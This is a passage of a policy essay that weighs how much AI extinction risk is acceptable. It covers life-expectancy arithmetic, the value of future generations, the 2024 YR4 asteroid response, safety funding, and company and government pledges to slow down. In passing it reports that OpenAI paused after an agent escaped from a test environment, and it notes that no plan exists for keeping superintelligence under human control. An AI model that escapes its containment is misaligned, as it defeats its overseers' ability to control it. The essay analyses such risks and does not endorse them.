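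Bostrom expects people's concern for their families to roughly cancel out, because grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This leaves out concern for people who don't exist yet, and even a little of that concern can change the best time to launch. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, launching after eight months, at a risk of nearly 19%, maximises life expectancy. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for humanity's survival, they could wait almost 11 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

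Another objection is that average life expectancy is a poor guide to what is right. Bostrom notes that the risk in the calculation can also stand for the share of the population that dies. Almost everyone would call a plan monstrous if it was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, but it would then pass the test, because 3% of 1,400 is 42 years per person on average, slightly more than 40.

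The gains may also be smaller or less evenly shared than the calculation assumes. If only a tenth of people received the treatments that let them live for 1,400 years, everyone else would bear the risk and gain nothing. A superintelligence controlled by a few powerful people might even make many lives worse than death, and the calculation includes no outcome worse than death.

Finally, people might live much longer without superintelligence, because ordinary medical research or narrower AI built for biology could produce some of the same treatments. If these doubled the average remaining life to 80 years, the limit for launching immediately would fall from 19% to 10%. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would justify longer delays, but he treats it as a variation on the model and doesn't estimate its probability. This is a serious gap because the whole argument for haste depends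 on people having no other way to avoid an early death.

### People who haven't been born

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, as David Thorstad recounts in *High risk, low reward*. The first would be a tragedy, but the survivors could rebuild over centuries. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all future lives.

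Bostrom estimated in 2013, on what Häggström calls conservative assumptions, that 10¹⁶ more people could live on Earth, more than a million for every person now alive. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives in expectation. If a tenth of the test case's 2% risk is a risk of extinction, the expected loss is 20 trillion lives, compared with between 16 million and 160 million when only people now alive are counted.

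Counting future people makes almost any avoidable risk of extinction intolerable. Giving eight billion people an extra 1,360 years each would add about 10¹³ years of life. If each of the 10¹⁶ future people would live for 100 years, extinction would destroy 10¹⁸ years of life. The break-even risk falls from 97% to about 0.001%, or 1 in 90,000. By the same arithmetic, humanity should wait a century for superintelligence if the delay would lower the chance of extinction by slightly more than a thousandth of a percentage point, even though nearly everyone now alive would die before then.

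Many people reject that conclusion. Some think that failing to create a happy person harms nobody, so extinction is bad only for those it kills and for those who wanted humanity to continue. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future lives, but now considers it an impractical detour when AI may kill people alive today.

Concern for future generations can also favour taking the risk. Jones reduced the discount rate until the distant future mattered almost as much as the present. When AI brought unlimited consumption but no medical benefit, the acceptable risk fell to 3.1%, or to 0.9% for people who tire of consumption faster. When AI also halved mortality, the acceptable risk rose above 90%, because everyone who ever lived would gain from the lower death rate. But in Jones's model, a society that rejects AI can never adopt it later. If a safer version could arrive a century later, most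 future people would get the medical benefits anyway, and counting them would again favour caution.

### A future that is dangerous anyway

The figure of 10¹⁶ future lives assumes that humanity will survive long enough for those people to live. Thorstad shows that this assumption fits badly with the view, common among people who worry about extinction, that the danger is already very high.

Suppose humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century, and each century it survives has the same value. It can expect four more centuries' worth of value, since 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on adds up to 4. If the risk is 0.1% a century, it can expect 999 centuries' worth.

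Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a tenth and doesn't affect later risks. If the risk is 20% per century, the programme raises the chance of surviving this century by two percentage points. Survival means this century and an average of four more, so the programme is worth 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 centuries. If the risk is 2% per century, the chance of survival rises by only 0.2 points, but survival means an average of 50 centuries, so the programme is again worth 0.002 × 50 = 0.1 centuries. Removing one percentage point of risk is therefore worth a tenth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%, because at 20% something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards. Even a programme that eliminated this century's risk would be worth only one century.

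This result doesn't apply if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% in this century and the next but 0.1% a century after that, the same programme is worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the programme is worth fewer than three centuries. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive, while the second will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left.

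Thorstad sees little reason to expect a short dangerous period. Hopes that humanity will grow wiser lack detail, and new technologies may keep creating new dangers. But he sets aside the possibility that a superintelligence that did what people intended might end the dangerous period by protecting them from pandemics, wars and later technologies. If so, nearly all of humanity's future may depend on whether that system is safe, and the case for caution is as strong as Bostrom's figures from 2013 suggest. If the danger will continue whatever happens with AI, the case rests mostly on the benefit to people now alive and their near descendants.

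### How far the acceptable risk moves

The table collects the results and adds a rough figure for a permanently dangerous future. In such a future, even people with the health of 20-year-olds could expect to live only about 340 more years, because extinction would cut most of their lives short.

| What the calculation assumes | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 10% growth, each doubling of consumption worth a quarter of the last | 1.9% |
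| The same, with mortality halved | 26.5% |
| Average remaining life of 60 years instead of 40 | 33% |
| Average remaining life of 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, discounted, with extra years worth less in a long life | 35% |
| 1,400 years, but waiting cuts the risk by 10% a year | 19% |
| The same, with the real death rate | 6% |
| 1,400 years, counting 10¹⁶ future people | 0.001% |
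| Counting future people who face a 20% risk every century | 41% |

Two people who agree on every forecast could therefore disagree by a factor of nearly 100,000 about how much risk to accept. A 2% chance of extinction exceeds the limit in only two rows, those for growth without medical progress and for 10¹⁶ future people.

Most of these limits come from comparing AI now with no AI ever, and few governments face that choice. They are more likely to consider a delay of a year or two, which gives less extreme results. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6.2 million more deaths. If the catastrophe in the test case would kill a tenth of humanity, a one-year delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowered the 2% chance by at least 0.8 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a reduction of 0.08 points would be enough.

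## Whether present spending and restraint match the stated odds

Many of the people who decide how fast to develop AI, or how much to spend on making it safe, have said how likely they think a disaster is. This makes it possible to run a consistency test, which compares what a person or institution does with what a standard would require at the probability they state. The test can use different standards, each of which detects a different failing.

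| Standard | What would be inconsistent for someone who states a 2% chance |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | Declining a precaution that costs much less than the harm it would prevent |
| Limits on tolerable risk | Accepting a risk from AI that they would forbid from a chemical plant, without explaining the difference |
| Precaution | Carrying on until critics prove the danger |
| Ignoring tiny probabilities | Treating the catastrophe as too unlikely to plan for |
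| Duties to the people at risk | Going ahead without seeking either consent or limits on everyone |
| Likelier harms first | Neglecting cheap measures that would also prevent smaller disasters |

If someone's precautions don't match the odds they state, then their estimate, their conduct or their standard for how much precaution a risk deserves has to change, but the mismatch doesn't show which. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and takes no precautions could become consistent by taking some, or by sincerely lowering the estimate to one in a million. An executive who has always said one in a million is consistent while doing nothing, even if the true chance is 10%. So comparing conduct with stated odds can't show that the odds are right, and people who state low odds or none pass this test most easily.

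It also works best when the people who state the odds also make the decisions. The experts who made the 2% forecast don't run governments or AI companies. The question for the test case is whether a society that accepted their forecast would behave as ours does.

### An asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting

Governments decided much of their response to asteroids before they needed it. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a worldwide group of observers, issues a warning when an object more than about 10 metres across has a greater than 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group works out how to deflect an asteroid or otherwise respond, but it activates fully only for one larger than 50 metres.

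A telescope in Chile first observed the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. A month later its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 had reached 1.2%. NASA's *Lessons Learned 2024 YR4* (2025) describes it as the most potentially hazardous object that planetary defence specialists had learned of in twenty years. It was several times larger than the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring over 1,500 people.

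The agreed steps began when the odds passed 1%. NASA notified other American agencies, and IAWN sent international warnings and coordinated more observations. The mission planners held a preliminary meeting in Vienna but did not fully activate, according to IFLScience's *An inside look at how humanity is dealing with the threat*. Estimates of the asteroid's size ran from 40 to 90 metres, so nobody yet knew whether it was above the planners' 50-metre threshold, and astronomers booked time on the James Webb Space Telescope to measure it. The odds peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025. Five days later they had fallen to 0.004%, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025).

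IAWN's first warning, *Potential Impact Notification 2024 YR4*, had said that the odds might climb to a couple of tens of percent but would more likely fall back below 1%. Better measurements can first raise the odds and then lower them. If astronomers can narrow an asteroid's path only to a band 100 Earths wide, with the Earth somewhere inside it, the chance of a hit is roughly 1%. If better measurements shrink the band to 32 Earths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. If more measurements shrink it until the Earth lies outside, the chance drops to almost nothing. Detlef Koschny, who chaired the mission planners, told Scientific American while the odds were still rising that "for now I would not be worried".

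None of this was expensive. NASA's planetary defence programme costs a few hundred million dollars a year, and its DART mission, which shifted a small asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing into it, cost about $325 million. At $10 million per life and 3.1% odds of impact, a successful mission at that price would have been worthwhile if an impact would have killed more than about 1,000 people. But it made sense to wait, because the possible impact was almost eight years away and a few more weeks of observation were likely to show whether the asteroid would hit.

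The response to the asteroid 2024 YR4 was consistent with the stated odds. Space agencies watched it more closely as soon as the odds justified it, and held off on costly steps while they waited for better evidence. Koschny could stay calm without neglecting anything because others had clear instructions to keep watching.

No comparable plan exists for AI, and no government has agreed in advance how to respond to a forecast like the experts' 2%. That figure would exceed a 1% trigger, and the event would kill at least 800 million people, whereas the asteroid might have flattened a city. The asteroid was also easy to handle for two reasons that don't apply to AI: astronomers could expect a few weeks of measurement to settle the odds, and no company stood to profit from its arrival.

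### What donors spend on AI safety

The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which covers eleven funders, add up to about $1.8 billion in expected giving to AI safety in 2026, up from roughly half a billion dollars in 2025. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which relies mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million also covers work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

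The field has grown quickly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017. Spending on AI itself is far larger. Goldman Sachs projects $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026. It also cites a common forecast of $794 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud computing companies, though not all of that is for AI.

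| 2026 | Amount | Multiple of donations to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to AI safety | $1.8 billion | 1 |
| 1% of American GDP | $310 billion | 170 |
| AI-related investment in the United States | $581 billion | 320 |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | $794 billion | 440 |
| AI-related investment worldwide | $1 trillion | 560 |

The donations do not include what AI companies and governments spend on safety. Companies could easily spend more than donors, but their safety spending is hard to separate from ordinary product work. For example, training a model to refuse requests for weapons designs protects both the public and the company's reputation.

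A ratio of 1 to 440 wouldn't prove neglect even if the total were complete. Data centres are expensive and research on whether models deceive their developers is fairly cheap, so the two budgets need not be similar. The 1% of GDP is also a weak benchmark, because the units in Jones's model don't match. The test under the expected-loss standard is whether the next dollar would be worth spending.

For someone who accepts the 2% forecast, spending another $1.8 billion would probably be worthwhile. On the earlier assumptions about the death toll and the value of a life, it would pay for itself, counting American lives alone, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1.9995%. Jones cautiously guessed that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level. If donors account for all current spending, another $1.8 billion would double it and cut the risk by about 0.7% of its level,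 a reduction worth about $46 billion to Americans. If companies and governments already spend three times as much as donors do, the same money would add only a quarter to the total, but the benefit would still be about $15 billion, or eight times the cost.

The 0.01% is a guess, and a funder could reasonably think it too high. Donations are on course to more than triple in a single year, and good researchers may be harder to find than money. Such a shortage would be a reason to expand as fast as people can be trained, but it wouldn't justify staying at $1.8 billion.

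### Promises to slow down

Restraint is harder to measure than spending, so most of the evidence is what companies have promised. On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, the four biggest AI developers all endorsed slower development, within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. But the companies' proposals depend on rivals joining in and, to some extent, on regulation.

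Anthropic once promised more than that. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it undertook to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change:

- Nobody could tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which means the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials are more informative, but by the time they finish, more powerful models are available.
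- The political climate had turned against regulation, so Anthropic couldn't count on governments to make its rivals adopt the same safeguards.
- One company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old promise with two conditional ones. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

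Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when a pause might matter most. Both also require good evidence about rivals, who keep much of their work secret, and without that evidence Anthropic has no duty to delay. By the precautionary standard, this wrongly places the burden of proof on the case for delay. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

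Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word by changing the policy. Estimates from its staff make the change harder to defend. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and, Axios reports, says that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. Hubinger doesn't set the company's pace, but Amodei does, and he puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Whether continuing to develop AI is consistent with such odds depends on whether they would fall if Anthropic stopped while others continued.

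OpenAI paused both training and testing in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". In OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that all the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could raise a limit as safety methods improved, but would first have to show that they had enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman also called it imperative to continue building smarter AI.

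Their suggested measure is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so better models have lower scores. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't give a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for violations.

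Anthropic answered within the week in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own figures on a closely related measure and offering to collaborate. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also warned that companies could easily game such a limit, because the measure reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A company at the limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to write code and solve problems. Even a limit that nobody could game would be a capability threshold, so it wouldn't show the public how much risk the companies were accepting.

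Government action is at a similarly early stage. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These steps carry out a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. The auditors are supposed to check the companies' internal controls against minimum standards, but those standards are not due until the end of January.

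Congress has three major proposals before it but has enacted none of them. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in December that each would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest towards reversing the burden of proof by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. On the experts' figures, the chance of catastrophe during those 18 months is about 0.1%, although no law would remove all of that risk.

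### When rivals carry on

Anthropic argues that others would carry on if one company paused, so that company would lose its ability to do safety research and the most careless developers would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

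The reasoning is sound if its premise is true. But Anthropic conceded in February that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of a problem. OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company can stop on its own, at least briefly, although nobody has shown whether the pause made the world safer.

Even when a company can't lower the risk by acting alone, that only changes what it should do. Suppose a set of safeguards would lower the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1.5% if every leading company adopted them, and would achieve nothing if only one did. A company that adopted them alone would waste its money. But a joint agreement would prevent at least 4 million expected deaths, so a company that made an agreement one percentage point more likely would prevent at least 40,000. Preventing the American share of those deaths is worth about $16.5 billion. Someone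 who says "we can't do this by ourselves" should therefore be willing to spend heavily on getting every company to join.

A company's actions can show whether it takes its stated odds seriously. It might support binding laws that constrain its own products, publish the data that rivals would need before trusting it, and let outsiders verify its claims. By this measure, the autumn of 2026 was better than the spring. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released figures that companies rarely share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its internal risk assessors have.

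Verification matters because conditional promises can fail even when everyone is sincere. If each company will slow down only after seeing strong evidence that the others have, and none can see what the others are doing, they all keep going. Astronomers in different countries can check one another's calculations by observing the same asteroid. AI companies need inspectors to check whether the others have slowed down, and the November proposal didn't provide any.

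### Enough for a company, a country or the world

Whether an effort is adequate depends partly on whose losses count. The table shows the value of a precaution that lowers the chance of the catastrophe by one in a million, assuming the minimum death toll and a value of $10 million per life. The company in the first row is hypothetical.

| Whose lives count | Number of people | Expected deaths prevented | Value |
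|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own staff | 5,000 | 0.0005 | $5,000 |
| Americans | 330 million | 33 | $330 million |
| Everyone | 8 billion | 800 | $8 billion |

(The last figure applies an American price to the whole world. Poorer countries use lower ones, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap with the first row.)

A company that considered only its own people would reject almost any precaution, even if it judged the odds correctly. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Jones writes that the externalities of AI companies' decisions are "clearly huge" and that the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that some other arrangement would leave everyone better off. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips that run AI and spend the revenue on safety research. For scale, 1% of the largest cloud companies' capital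 spending would be about $8 billion a year, more than four times what donors give.

Countries have the same problem on a larger scale. If the United States spent the right amount to protect Americans, it would ignore about 96% of the lives at risk. It would still do far more than a company that protected only its staff.

It seems best to judge spending for society as a whole, because a precaution saves the same number of lives whoever pays for it. By that measure, a world that accepts the 2% forecast is probably spending too little, and it has no agreed limit on the risk. Blame has to be judged separately, because no single company or donor controls total spending. A donor who gives generously has done enough even if the field remains short of money. A company must do more, because its own work adds to the danger. It should take the precautions that help regardless of what its rivals do,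 and work openly for rules that would bind them all.

Governments have a weaker excuse than companies for not acting alone, because they can write rules for every company within their borders. The American government's excuse is competition with China. Huamani and Chan describe a White House that doesn't want to lose its lead, and a unilateral American halt might give that lead to a less careful developer. But like a company, a government that accepts a 2% chance of catastrophe and rejects a halt only because of a rival should be putting serious effort into an agreement with that rival and into ways of checking that both sides keep it.
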